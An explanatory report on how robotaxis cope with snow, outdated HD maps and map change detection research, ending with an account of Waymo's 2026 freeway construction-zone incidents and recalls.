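On 3 March Waymo released videos of its cars driving in snow in six cities. In the Philadelphia clip, the car drives along a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow. PhillyVoice notes that the roads in New York, Denver and Detroit looked tougher. Waymo chose the clips, so they show that its cars can handle such streets but not how often a supervising driver had to take over.

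Driverless cars were more likely to meet winter weather in the South. In late January, forecasters expected up to an inch (2.5 cm) of ice in Atlanta, where Waymo ran a driverless service across 65 square miles (168 square kilometres). On the Friday before the storm, Waymo had not yet changed its service and said it would adjust as needed, while May Mobility said it would suspend rides if necessary, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). Georgia officials had asked everyone to stay off the roads from Saturday evening.

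Steven Waslander, a robotics professor at the University of Toronto who helped create CADC, said in February that no commercial automated service was operating in winter conditions or freezing rain, but that many winter conditions had proved reasonably manageable in research. Alaska News' *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026) quotes him and reports that Waymo's published safety data, through June 2026, include no snow. The company's comparisons with human drivers therefore provide no evidence about its safety on snowy roads.

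### The current winter so far

Waymo opened its driverless service in Denver to the public on 1 September 2026, and a spokesperson called the city its first true winter-weather market. City officials counted 60 vehicles across 50 square miles (130 square kilometres) in November, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026) reported more than 100 in early December. Police told the city council that they had responded to four minor crashes involving Waymo's cars, none of them Waymo's fault. The driving errors the two outlets describe happened at a farmers' market, in roadworks and on fresh asphalt, not in snow.

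Driverless cars may not carry passengers through a Denver snowstorm, even after a public launch there. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported on 23 November that Waymo was still testing its cars in snow. Waymo says it uses trained human drivers to validate the system in snowy cities. It plans to limit or pause service, possibly for days at a time, when the weather is worse than the conditions it has validated.

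*Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) reports that Waymo began testing without a human at the wheel in Detroit in October, and at first offered rides only to its employees. Tesla is also bringing robotaxis to the area, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Tesla's cars use only cameras, so when snow covers the road they can't match lidar or radar data to a map and must rely more on visible landmarks, tyre tracks and other vehicles. A winter in the same city could help compare the two designs, if both companies publish how often they suspend service and how often humans intervene.

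Waymo is collecting data on heavier snow in Alaska, where it also plans tests on a closed course. Residents saw its test vehicles near Fairbanks airport in mid-November. The head of the city's transport planning organisation said the local difficulties include ice fog, ridges of ploughed snow and markings hidden under ice (KUAC radio, cited in RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?*, 2026). Waymo said a specialist would be at the wheel.

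Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service in November because of rain and flooding, but the suspensions also show why the timing of a pause matters in snow. On 18 November it stopped the service at around 11 a.m., on a morning when one of its cars blocked a flooded junction and another broke down on a flooded road, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Five days later, with more storms forecast, it stopped at 4 a.m. Pausing early matters at least as much in snow, because a stranded robotaxi can block the plough that would have cleared the road.

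## How does a car notice that the road has changed since it was mapped?

A car can notice that a road has changed by comparing its live sensor data with the stored map, a task called map change detection. This is hard because real changes are rare and most mismatches have some other cause. A pedestrian crossing may seem missing because a van is parked on it, traffic has worn the paint away, or the car's estimate of its own position is off by half a metre.

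### Which changes are dangerous?

The danger of an outdated map depends on what the car would do if it followed the map. A moved kerb can damage a wheel, but it is one of the easier changes to handle because lidar can measure the kerb's height and the planner avoids obstacles whether or not they are on the map.

Repainted lanes are harder to notice, because the car can drive along either the old lanes or the new ones. If a crew has turned three lanes into two, a car that follows the old lines may straddle a new line, with traffic on both sides.

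A new pedestrian crossing mostly affects how early the car slows down. The car should brake for a person in the road even where there is no crossing, but if a crossing isn't on the map, the car may not slow for somebody waiting on the pavement. If a crew has removed a crossing, the car may brake for no reason and surprise the driver behind.

Changes to traffic lights are more serious. The software may look for lights only in the parts of the camera image where the map shows them. If the city has since put lights at a junction that had none, the car could run a red light because the software didn't look for one there.

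Reversing a one-way street is probably the most dangerous change, and it leaves little evidence because the kerbs, lanes and buildings stay where they were. The car has to notice a few new signs, the arrows on the road, or the direction parked cars face. If it misses them, it will drive towards oncoming traffic.

### Why can't survey cars keep the map up to date?

In *Trust, but Verify* (2022), Lambert and Hays measured how often city streets change, using five months of data from the test fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving car company. They divided the maps of six US cities into squares 30 metres across and counted the squares where the lane markings or crossings had permanently changed. Over the five months, 6.8 of every 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh, compared with 0.7 in Palo Alto.

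When Argo's cars entered a 30-metre map square, it had changed about once in every 18,124 times, or roughly once every 540 km. At that rate, a fleet that drives a million miles a week would enter about 3,000 changed squares a week, although many would be repeat visits. The count leaves out highways. It also leaves out temporary roadworks, which Lambert and Hays say alter city streets far more often than permanent changes do.

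Suppose a city has 3,000 km of streets, or 100,000 squares, and changes as fast as Pittsburgh. About 680 squares would change in five months, or four or five a day. A survey car that maps 100 km a day would need 30 days to cover the city, so a change would be 15 days old on average when the car found it. Checking every street daily would take 30 survey cars, and nearly everything they recorded would already be on the map.

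Robotaxis already drive many of the same streets every day, so an operator can use them to look for changes. Researchers have developed three main ways for software to detect these changes.

### Checking detected objects against the map

The oldest method works like checking items off a list. For traffic lights, it has four steps:

1. An object detector finds the lights in the camera image.
2. The software uses the car's estimated position to calculate where each mapped light should appear in the image.
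3. It pairs each detected light with a mapped one.
4. It reports a mapped light with no partner as removed, and a detected light with no partner as new.

Mistakes in the early steps cause false reports in the last one. An object detector gives each possible light a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the detector discards a dim but real light, and the software reports it as removed. If the threshold is too low, the detector accepts a red shop sign, and the software reports it as a new traffic light. A small error in the car's heading may also shift the expected position of a distant light far enough that the software pairs it with the wrong light in a cluster.

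He, Jiang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Diff-Net* that the underlying problem is tuning each step for its own purpose. A detector that balances missed traffic lights against false detections well isn't necessarily the best one for finding changes.

### Drawing the map into the camera image

*Diff-Net*, which researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu developed, replaces the separate steps with one network. The software first draws the mapped traffic lights as solid patches on a blank image, where they should appear in the camera image. The network extracts features from the drawing and the camera image and calculates the difference between them. It then draws a box around each light and labels it as correct, missing from the map, or no longer there. If a portable traffic light has moved, the network should output one box at the old position and another at the new one.

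He and colleagues trained the network mostly on invented changes because they had few real ones. On single images, its mean average precision (a score that combines missed and false detections over a range of confidence thresholds) was 88%, compared with 44% for the older method. On short video clips, the older method scored 42% and the network scored 68%, or 76% when it could also use information from earlier frames.

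The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method. An ordinary object detector outputs nothing where a light has disappeared, so the researchers had to improvise a score for removed lights from boxes the detector would normally discard.

The researchers also tested the methods on 44 clips of real changes from four Chinese cities. *Diff-Net* with its memory of earlier frames classified 81% of the clips correctly, compared with 56% for the older method. The result is encouraging because the network was trained only on data from Beijing, and traffic lights look different in other cities. But 44 clips is a small test, and one accuracy figure doesn't separate missed changes from false alarms. The researchers considered the method ready to help maintain a map, which is a less demanding task than deciding where a car may drive.

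### The *Trust, but Verify* dataset

Lambert and Hays applied a similar idea to lanes and crossings, and tested it on many more real changes. Argo's staff searched thousands of hours of fleet recordings made over more than nine months. One group of reviewers identified possible changes, another confirmed them, and a third described what had changed. The reviewers marked each changed crossing or lane line on the map so the researchers could work out which moments of a drive were close enough to the change to count as a mismatch.

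The public dataset has 1,043 recordings, averaging 54 seconds each. Of these, 799 are for training and have correct maps. The other 244 are for validation and testing, and more than 200 of them contain real changes. Most of the changed stretches involve lane markings rather than crossings, partly because a repainted line can continue for hundreds of metres. The researchers chose test recordings in which the change was unambiguous, so the test leaves out cases that confused the reviewers.

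The training recordings contain no real changes, so the researchers made artificial ones by editing the maps, which is much easier than editing the camera images convincingly. Deleting a crossing from the map makes the images look as though a crew has just painted one, and adding a crossing to the map makes them look as though a crew has removed one. The other edits delete a lane line, change its colour or pattern (from dashed to solid, for example), or add a cycle lane.

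The edits had to be plausible. The software placed most false crossings near junctions, at right angles to the traffic, and made them 2 to 4 metres wide. It changed lane lines over several connected segments, since real crews rarely repaint just one short piece. To add a cycle lane, it split the rightmost lane in half.

The researchers then trained networks to judge whether the map still matched the road at each moment of a drive. Some networks received the front camera's image with the map drawn from the same viewpoint. Others received a view from above, which the software assembled from 70 camera images. For the front view, the software used lidar to identify mapped features hidden behind other objects and left them out of the drawing. Otherwise, a crossing behind a lorry would look like one that no longer existed.

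For each network, the table gives the average of its accuracy on changed scenes and its accuracy on unchanged scenes. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the network received | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera and map, combined at the start | 84% | 73% |
| View from above and map, combined at the start | 91% | 67% |
| Front camera and map, processed separately | 81% | 50% |
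| Map alone, drawn from the front camera's viewpoint | 84% | 54% |

The network in the last row had no information about the real road, yet it did as well on artificial changes as the best front-camera network. It had learned to recognise edited maps from signs such as oddly asymmetrical crossings at a junction. On real changes, it did little better than guessing. A high score on artificial changes can therefore mean that a network is good at recognising edited maps.

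Even the network that did best on real changes missed 28% of the changed scenes and raised a false alarm in 26% of the unchanged ones. At those rates, if only one place in 18,124 has changed, fewer than one alarm in 6,000 would be real. A similar network was fast enough, needing only about 2 milliseconds per image, plus the time to label the road surface and markings. Lambert and Hays concluded that the accuracy was still far too low for use on a car. They also assumed that the car knew its exact position, which it would not always know on the road.

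### Building a fresh map and comparing the two

*ExelMap* (Wild, Ericson and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that builds a new local map as the car drives, which is called online map construction, and marks what has changed. This saves a person from searching the whole scene for the difference, as they would have to if the network reported only "changed". The network uses the stored map and images from cameras all around the car, and covers an area 50 metres across. It also estimates whether each lane or crossing has been added or removed.

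A network that is given the old map can do well in training just by copying it, because nearly everything on the map is still correct. Wild and colleagues therefore designed the network to build its map from scratch and use the old map as one more source of information.

The network was tested on 20 new pedestrian crossings and 46 removed ones, all real changes taken from *Trust, but Verify*. It recognised a new crossing in 87% of the images that contained one, but recognised a removed crossing in only 12%.

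Most of this difference came from the training data, which contained about nine new crossings for every removed one. The researchers could create a "new" crossing automatically by deleting a real one from the map. To create a "removed" crossing, they had to draw an invented one in a plausible place. Lambert and Hays had automated this step, but Wild and colleagues found that the automatic edits weren't varied enough and drew theirs by hand.

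The network did better when it had a whole recording in which to detect a change. At its most sensitive setting, it raised an alarm in 94% of the recordings that contained a change, but also in all four that didn't. A stricter setting still caught 94% of the changes and raised a false alarm in only one of the four, although four recordings are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Many false alarms occurred when a crossing was just coming into view, and the network corrected them as the car got closer. It also missed changes behind other vehicles and misjudged a faded crossing.

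*ExelMap*'s average precision was 82% for all crossings in the updated map but only 19% for the changed ones. Most crossings hadn't changed, so a program could get a high overall score just by copying the old map. Wild and colleagues criticise earlier research on updating maps for reporting only the overall score.

### Results from 2025

*RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at the Chinese company Alibaba that combines change detection with localisation. It identifies which features of the stored map still match the road and which are outdated, and adds any new ones. In a test on real crossings, it recognised 49% of the changes and 66% of the unchanged scenes, an average of 57%. Lambert and Hays' method averaged 54% in the same test, and both averages are close to what guessing would achieve. The test covered only crossings, so these results aren't comparable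 with the 73% in the table.

The more useful finding may be that excluding outdated map features helps a car locate itself. A car that matches its surroundings to an outdated lane line will misjudge its position, which can make other parts of the map look wrong. When *RTMap* excluded the features it classified as outdated, its average sideways position error fell from 16.3 to 12.5 centimetres.

*RTMap* also merges the local maps from several drives, giving more weight to the features that each drive measured precisely. On straight roads, the merged map's mean average precision was 46% after two drives and 58% after three. Three earlier methods scored 37% to 40% on the same roads. Du and colleagues had only 15 groups of overlapping drives for this test, six of them on straight roads.

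*SceneEdited* (2025) addresses the shortage of examples by simulating outdated maps of whole cities. For each camera image, its software uses lidar scans to discard changed objects that the camera couldn't have seen, then marks the rest. This should supply far more training data, but a network trained on it could still learn to recognise the simulated edits instead of real changes to the road.

### How many cars have to report a change?

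Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms, because so few places have changed. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 places has changed, and that a car raises an alarm at 90% of the changed places and 5% of the unchanged ones. About 98% of its alarms would then be false. These numbers are invented, but they are more favorable than any of the test results above.

Out of 100,000 places, 100 have changed. The car raises an alarm at 90 of these and at 4,995 of the 99,900 unchanged places. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct.

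A fleet can improve on this by pooling reports from several cars. A car is 18 times as likely to raise an alarm at a changed place as at an unchanged one (90% against 5%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a real change by 18. The odds start at 1 to 999, and alarms from three cars raise them to 5,832 to 999, a probability of about 85%.

The fleet also has to count the cars that raise no alarm. A car with a clear view misses a real change only 10% of the time, so if a fourth car passes without raising an alarm, the probability of a real change falls from 85% to 38%. Three alarms from 20 cars would be strong evidence that nothing had changed, because a real change should have produced about 18 alarms. A system that updated the map after any three alarms would eventually make false corrections almost everywhere in the city.

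The 85% also depends on the cars making their mistakes independently, but cars with the same software often make the same mistakes. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but one unchanged place in 100 has a permanent feature, such as a dark tar seam that looks like a new lane line, that triggers an alarm from every car. A single alarm is then just as likely to be correct as before.

| Cars that pass, all raising an alarm | Chance of a real change if errors are independent | Chance if 1% of unchanged places fool every car |
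|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 24% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 85% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 99% | 6.2% |

With the shared fault, the chance of a real change after three alarms is only 7%. More alarms don't help, because places that cause false alarms in every car are ten times as common as real changes. The fleet needs a different kind of evidence, such as a lidar measurement, a second detection method, or a person's review of the images.

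Occlusion can also make several cars wrong at once. If a removal van stands on a crossing all morning, every robotaxi that passes may report that the crossing has gone. These reports amount to one piece of evidence, so the fleet should wait for a car that passes in the afternoon or from the other direction. A row of buses could instead hide a new crossing from every car in the nearest lane. Software should record those passes as "couldn't see", because counting them as "no change" would cancel out the reports from cars with a better view.

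### What should the first car do?

The first robotaxi to reach a changed road can't wait for other cars to confirm the change. At the junction from the start of this report, a crew has built a kerb across the left-turn lane. The car must avoid the kerb as soon as it is detected, even if the car's change detector gives only a 1.8% chance that the map is outdated. The car should also ignore the old lane's stop line and arrow. If the lane for going straight still matches the map, the car can continue straight and find another way to turn left.

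When there is no physical obstacle, the car can often act in a way that is safe under both the old layout and the new one. It can slow down for a crossing that appears either on the map or in the camera image. If it can't find a mapped traffic light, it can treat the junction as one with broken lights and stop before going on. If a one-way street may have been reversed, the car has no way to drive along it that is safe under both layouts, so it should stay out and take a detour.

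The response to a weak alarm also must not disrupt the drive much. A car with a 5% false-alarm rate that passes 200 places a day will raise about ten false alarms. Slowing down slightly to get a better view is acceptable ten times a day, but stopping in the road is not.

### From the first report to a new map

The car then sends the operator its position, some camera images and lidar data, and the part of the map that seems wrong. A server groups this report with others from the same place. Wild and colleagues point out that identifying the exact feature that changed makes reports easier to share and reduces the computing needed to process them.

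The operator can send a warning long before it changes the map. The warning might tell other cars to avoid a left-turn lane or approach it slowly. A permanent edit needs much stronger evidence, because a wrong edit could remove a real stop line from the map of every car in the fleet, while a wrong warning sends a few cars on a detour. Wild and colleagues expect that people will have to check changes to stop the map from gradually getting worse.

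The reviewer must draw the new kerb at the junction, delete the old lane and its stop line, work out which lane may now turn left, and pair that lane with the right signal. Somebody must then test the new map, as Waymo does before it sends a map to its fleet. The first cars to use the map provide a further check, because their alarms at the junction should stop.

How long this takes depends partly on how many robotaxis use the road. Suppose the crew finishes the kerb at 4 a.m., and a robotaxi passes every 20 minutes from 6 a.m. The third alarm arrives at 6:40. A reviewer confirms the change by 8:40, and the new map reaches the fleet at 12:40. By then, 20 cars have driven through the junction using the old map, although the last 17 could have received a warning. On a street with one robotaxi a day, the third alarm would arrive two days after the first, and faster reviewing would hardly shorten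 the delay.

The update at the busy junction took four hours from the reviewer's decision, six from the third alarm, and almost nine from the change itself, and an operator could truthfully report any of these figures. Published update times are therefore comparable only if operators measure from the same event and report the same kind of update. A warning to avoid a lane can reach the fleet within minutes, while a redrawn junction takes hours of checking.

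## Can a car drive without a stored map, or with a wrong one?

Online map construction, in which a car draws a local map from live sensor data, could replace a stored map as well as reveal changes to it. If this worked well enough, a robotaxi company could open in a new city without surveying every street, and its cars would have no stored map to go out of date when a junction was rebuilt. Wild and colleagues judged in their 2024 paper *ExelMap* that such maps were not yet good enough for safe driving.

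### From camera images to ordered points

Much of the later research builds on *MapTR* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a network that turns images from cameras all around the car into a map of road edges, lane dividers and the outlines of pedestrian crossings. The map usually covers an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide, centred on the car.

The network first extracts visual features from each image, such as the edge of a painted strip, and transfers them to a grid that represents the road from above. This is difficult because a camera image doesn't record distance. The simplest method assumes that the road is flat. Suppose this method estimates that a line is 30 metres from a camera mounted 2 metres above the road. If the road there is 20 centimetres higher than assumed, the line is only 27 metres away. MapTR instead learns which parts of the images to combine for each square of the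 grid, using the known positions and angles of the cameras as a guide.

A second part of the network, the decoder, turns the grid into lines. It starts with a fixed set of queries, which are lists of numbers learned in training. Each query represents one point on one possible line, so a network that can output up to 50 lines of 20 points each has 1,000 queries. Each query is the sum of a part shared by all the points on the same line and a part for the point's place along the line. The decoder repeatedly adjusts the queries using features from the grid. A final layer converts each query into a position in metres and labels each group of 20 points as a road edge, a divider, a crossing or nothing.

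Earlier models worked less directly. According to *PredMapNet* (2026), HDMapNet produced a grid of labelled squares, which separate software then turned into lines, and VectorMapNet output each line's points one after another. MapTR outputs all the points at once.

To train the network, researchers compare its output with the lines on an accurate map. The network may output the left kerb as its third line or its thirtieth, so the training software first pairs each true line with one of the outputs. It gives every possible pair a mismatch score, based on the distance between the points and whether the label is right. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the set of pairs with the lowest total score. The training loss adds up the remaining errors in position and label, and penalises any unpaired output that isn't labelled "nothing".

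The software must also allow for point order, because the list of points along a lane divider could start from either end. If the network drew a straight 20-metre divider perfectly but numbered the points from the opposite end, a point-by-point comparison would give an average error of about 10.5 metres. *MapNeXt* (2024) explains that MapTR avoids this by accepting every order that describes the same shape. A divider has two valid orders, while a crossing with 20 points has 40 because its outline can start at any point and run in either direction.

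### How accurate is a predicted map?

The usual score is mean average precision, which is also used in research on map change detection. A predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance from the true line is below a threshold. This distance is the average distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other, calculated in both directions. The usual thresholds are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, and the final score is an average over all three thresholds and the three kinds of line.

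Suppose a network detects every line and adds no false ones, but draws each line 0.7 metres too far to one side. It scores 0% at the strictest threshold and 100% at the other two, for an average of 67%. Yet a 0.7-metre error would use up nearly all the spare room on each side of a robotaxi in its lane. The score also leaves out traffic lights, stop lines and turning rules, because the standard test covers only three kinds of line.

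### Tests on familiar streets

Researchers mostly test these models on nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, or on Argoverse 2, which covers six US cities. Both datasets use separate drives for training and testing, but the cars often drove along the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 85% of the test samples in nuScenes, and 42% of those in Argoverse 2, were recorded within 5 metres of a training sample.

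A network can therefore score well by recognising a building or a sign and outputting the lines it learned for that place, without working out the layout of the road. The datasets were designed mainly for detecting and predicting the movements of vehicles and pedestrians. Revisiting a street matters less for those tasks, since the traffic is different each time.

Lilja and colleagues re-split the data so that no test streets appeared in the training set, then retrained several models. The table gives the results for MapTRv2, the successor to MapTR. In the last column, the nuScenes figure comes from unfamiliar districts of Singapore and the Argoverse 2 figure from unfamiliar cities.

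| Dataset | Original test | New streets in the same cities | New districts or cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7% | 26.2% | 21.4% |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3% | 55.2% | 45.5% |

Other results support the explanation that the networks had memorised places. After training on the original division of the nuScenes data, MapTR drew a lane divider behind trucks and barriers, and the edge of a side road that was completely hidden from the cameras. It worked from a single moment of the drive, so it couldn't have detected these lines earlier. After training on the new division, it drew neither.

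Training MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 25 percentage points on the original data, but by less than one point on new streets. The extra images apparently helped the network memorise places rather than learn to map new ones.

The smaller drop on Argoverse 2 is encouraging. That dataset covers about 17 square kilometres, compared with 5 for nuScenes, so networks trained on it probably had to learn more general patterns. A large robotaxi fleet could collect far more varied data than either dataset contains. Still, a map that scores 55% has many lines missing or out of place.

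Newer benchmarks are split more carefully by location. For example, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) reserved all the training-type recordings from Washington, D.C., for validation in *ArgoTweak*. In their experiments, a network without a stored map scored 39%. This isn't directly comparable with the scores in the table, partly because the thresholds for lanes were looser, at 1, 2 and 3 metres. But it suggests that building a map from cameras alone was still hard in 2025.

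### Starting from an old map

An operator often has an older map, though parts of it may be wrong. *Mind the map!* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes MapEX, a model that gives this map to the network as queries. MapEX represents each old line by 20 evenly spaced points. The first two numbers in a point's query are its coordinates, the next three show the type of line, and the rest are zeros. These queries replace some of the learned ones. The decoder then compares the old line with the camera data and can keep, move or delete it.

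The researchers had no real outdated maps for nuScenes, so they altered correct ones. In one test, they deleted half the dividers and crossings, added some false crossings and slightly warped the map. MapEX scored 86% with the altered map, compared with 61% for the camera-only network. The best earlier model in their comparison scored 79% without a map, but it used a much larger image network.

Much of MapEX's advantage came from copying the altered map it was given. A version that received this map but no camera data scored 73%, more than the cameras alone. The alterations had hardly affected the road edges, and MapEX scored 99% on them. On crossings, where the map was much less reliable, it scored 74%, compared with 60% for the camera-only network. All these results come from the standard nuScenes data, so memorised streets probably raised the camera-only scores too. On an unfamiliar street,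 the cameras would do worse and an old map should help more, if the network can identify which parts are still correct.

A network may also ignore a map that is right. In another test, the old map contained only road edges, all in exactly the right place, yet the network scored below 80% on those edges in two of three training runs. Sun and colleagues prevented this by giving the network the matches between old and true lines during training, as long as the two lines were less than a metre apart on average.

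### How a network learns to copy

A network trained only with correct maps learns to copy the map and ignore the cameras, because camera data can only add errors to a map that is already right. Bateman, Xu and colleagues at Nuro, a US self-driving company, call this a "pass-through" model in *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models* (2024).

A car can sensibly rely on an old map to some extent. Suppose that 2% of mapped lines have disappeared since the survey, and that the camera misses 10% of the lines that are still there and falsely detects 5% of those that have gone. If the camera detects nothing where the map shows a line, the chance that the line has gone is only 16%. It is therefore reasonable for the car to keep the line after one poor view, but not after several clear views that also show a new kerb across the lane.

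The usual remedy is to corrupt the map during training, so that copying it no longer works. Bateman and colleagues tried seven kinds of corruption. They deleted, duplicated or mislabelled lines. They also moved individual points, whole lines or the entire map, and bent the map so that neighbouring kerbs and lanes shifted together.

A network can repair some kinds of map corruption without using the sensors. If random errors make a lane line jagged, the network can smooth it. If one line has moved, the lines beside it may show where it belongs. But if the whole map has shifted and rotated, only the sensor data can show by how much.

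### Three years out of date

Nuro had kept its old maps, so Bateman and colleagues could test their networks on real changes. They gave each network the company's 2020 map along with lidar and camera data, and used the 2023 map as the correct answer. They tested on 1,240 recordings, each 30 seconds long, from areas that had changed between the two maps, and kept these areas out of the training data.

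The table compares several training methods. The first column of scores is for correct maps with small artificial errors, and the second is for the real outdated maps.

| Corruption during training | Artificial errors | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 82.4% |
| A little of most kinds | 99.3% | 85.7% |
| The same, with larger shifts and rotations of the whole map | 99.4% | 86.5% |
| The same as the second row, but with 80% of lines deleted | 60.1% | 60.7% |

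The network in the first row copied the 2020 map and still scored 82%, because most lines in a changed area stay where they were. Training on deliberately corrupted maps raised the score by at most about four points. The same networks corrected the researchers' artificial errors almost perfectly, much better than they corrected real changes. A network trained with 80% of the map's lines deleted did worse on real changes than one trained without any map.

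The paper's examples are more worrying than its averages. The network correctly redrew many altered kerbs and driveways. But it mostly reproduced the old layout where a crew had built a new road or added a central reservation at a junction, which are the kinds of change that make an old map most dangerous.

Part of the problem is that real changes come in groups. A crew that moves a kerb may also move a lane and a crossing, and the camera images show all these changes. According to *M3TR* (2024), most artificial changes are not logically consistent with the sensor data. *M3TR* instead removes certain types of line from the map and trains the network to fill them in. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) trains a single network under three conditions: with no earlier information, with its own recent predictions, and with those predictions plus an imperfect map. The network can therefore still produce a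 map when the stored one is missing.

Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt edited maps by hand to create realistic older versions for *ArgoTweak*. A network detected real changes less accurately than the kind of artificial changes it had trained on. The gap was 36 points after training on changes generated by a script and 3.5 points after training on the handmade ones.

That is a large improvement in detecting changes, but drawing them correctly is harder. One *ArgoTweak* network had an average precision of 79% for unchanged parts of the map and only 14% for changed parts. The 14% is a strict measure, because a changed lane or crossing counted only if the network also recognised that it had changed. As with *ExelMap*, the network's overall score, 79%, did not reflect its poor performance on changed parts.

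Researchers still disagree about how closely to build the old map into the network. Bateman and colleagues first treated the map as a second input alongside the sensor data, but the network didn't use it enough. They then used the old lines as queries, as MapEX does. Wild and colleagues found that treating the map as a second input was more flexible and handled large changes better. The choice may depend on whether an operator worries more about losing correct map data or keeping wrong data.

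### The dispute over HD maps

Sun and colleagues note that "map-free" cars still tend to use ordinary satnav maps, and cite a 2019 article by Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving models. A car can use a satnav map to work out that it should turn left at the next junction, but the map doesn't show exactly where the left-turn lane is. The dispute is about whether the car should have that lane-level detail before it arrives.

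Waymo's argument for mapping streets in advance is strongest for features that are distant or hidden, and for matching traffic signals to lanes. A 60-metre online map, which the car builds as it drives, extends only 30 metres ahead of the car. At 50 km/h, the car covers that distance in about two seconds.

Nuro's experience suggests that a long-standing objection to HD maps, that roads change too often, is only partly true. *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales* (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, away from construction sites, many mapped features stayed the same for months or years. Companies could therefore detect the changes and have people repair the map.

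Cost is the stronger objection to stored maps. According to the same Nuro article, mapping slows expansion into new areas and may never pay for itself where there is little traffic. This matters especially to Tesla, whose customers may drive on almost any road. Tesla and Wayve therefore aim to work out the lanes from live sensor data, with a light map or no HD map. Their cars also have no detailed lane record to go out of date, but they have less information when snow or a lorry hides the lanes.

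In 2024 Nuro was exploring a mixed approach, in which a network would use the stored map where it was correct and the sensors where it was not. The company hoped this would reduce map maintenance. In its tests, the network could handle small changes but not major ones. Waymo's use of its map as a "prior" is similar, though Waymo still prepares its maps carefully. The companies disagree more about how much a car should have to work out for itself than about whether it should use live evidence.

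Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates can't show which company is right about maps, because other differences between the companies could also affect those rates. Their cars use different sensors, and most Teslas have a driver who can correct a mistake before it causes a crash. The companies also operate on different roads, in different weather and at different speeds.

Comparisons within Waymo's own driving don't help either, because Waymo chooses which streets to map and then drives on those. A fair test would use the same car and software at the same junctions with a correct map, an outdated map and no HD map. A company could do this safely in simulation or on a closed course. The test would have to include junctions rebuilt since they were mapped, because unchanged streets would favour the stored map.

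### Can a car remember a road without a map?

An end-to-end driving model doesn't need to output a lane map. If a crew has built a kerb across the left-turn lane, the model can steer round the kerb and follow the cars ahead without working out which mapped lane has disappeared. It also has no stored stop line that could make it brake in the wrong place.

But such a model may still have learned the old layout. Lilja and colleagues tested networks that draw maps, but networks that drive could memorise places in the same way. A model trained on thousands of trips through the junction might recognise the building on the corner and plan the usual left turn. Its memory of the street could then be outdated, just as a stored map can.

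This kind of memory is harder to correct than an HD map, where an editor can delete the lane and a colleague can check that it has gone. No single number in a neural network represents the lane, so engineers have to retrain the model with new recordings, then test whether it still plans the old turn and whether its driving has changed elsewhere. A live sensor view of the new kerb may be enough to override the memory, but engineers would have to test this.

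The better results on Argoverse 2 suggest that varied training data should reduce the problem. A large fleet also records many roadworks, so its model can learn that familiar streets sometimes change. Good driving through ordinary roadworks is only weak evidence that the model has learned this, because cones and workers make the change obvious. A reversed one-way street with a few new signs would be a harder test.

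Waymo's objection that pure end-to-end models are hard to inspect applies here too. If a model outputs only a path and the car heads for the new kerb, engineers could look for the cause by replaying the scene in simulation with a different building on the corner. If the path changes, the model was probably relying on the building.

Engineers can more easily tell that a model has missed a kerb if it also outputs the road layout, as Waymo's does. But a correct drawing of the kerb doesn't prove that the model used it to choose the path, so engineers would still need to move the kerb in simulation and check whether the path changes.

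## Why did robotaxis drive into closed freeway lanes in 2026?

A freeway closure can make a map wrong for a single night. Crews set out cones after the evening traffic and remove them before morning, so if an operator spent several hours redrawing the map, the closure might be over by the time it finished. The car has to detect the closure from the cones and signs on the road, or receive a warning before it gets there. Between April and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into freeway roadworks or closed lanes at least 24 times, and the company issued two recalls as a result.

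### Phoenix in April, the Bay Area in May

On 11 April a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into the roadworks beyond. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo described the sites as pre-planned construction zones in its amended report to NHTSA, dated 2 July. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

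On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into an adjacent lane where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

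Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation driving system (recall 26E035). These were the cars that could drive on freeways without a human at the wheel.

The events came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. This is unsurprising because cars with the same software often make the same mistakes. If several cars entered the same closure in turn, a warning from the first could have kept the others out. Waymo's report doesn't give times or exact locations, so it is unclear how many of the events such a warning would have prevented.

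### Two causes, two remedies

Waymo's report lists the causes as wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the roadworks, or both. For the Phoenix events, it mentions only a failure to recognise the closure signs. For 18 May, it gives both causes but not how many of the seven cars each affected.

The two causes need different remedies. Suppose, for example, that a lorry is squeezing into the robotaxi's lane, and the next lane is empty because cones have closed it. If the robotaxi stays in its lane, it has to brake hard, which counts as a loss of 10 units. If it moves over, its expected loss is the probability that the next lane is closed multiplied by the planner's penalty for entering a closed lane.

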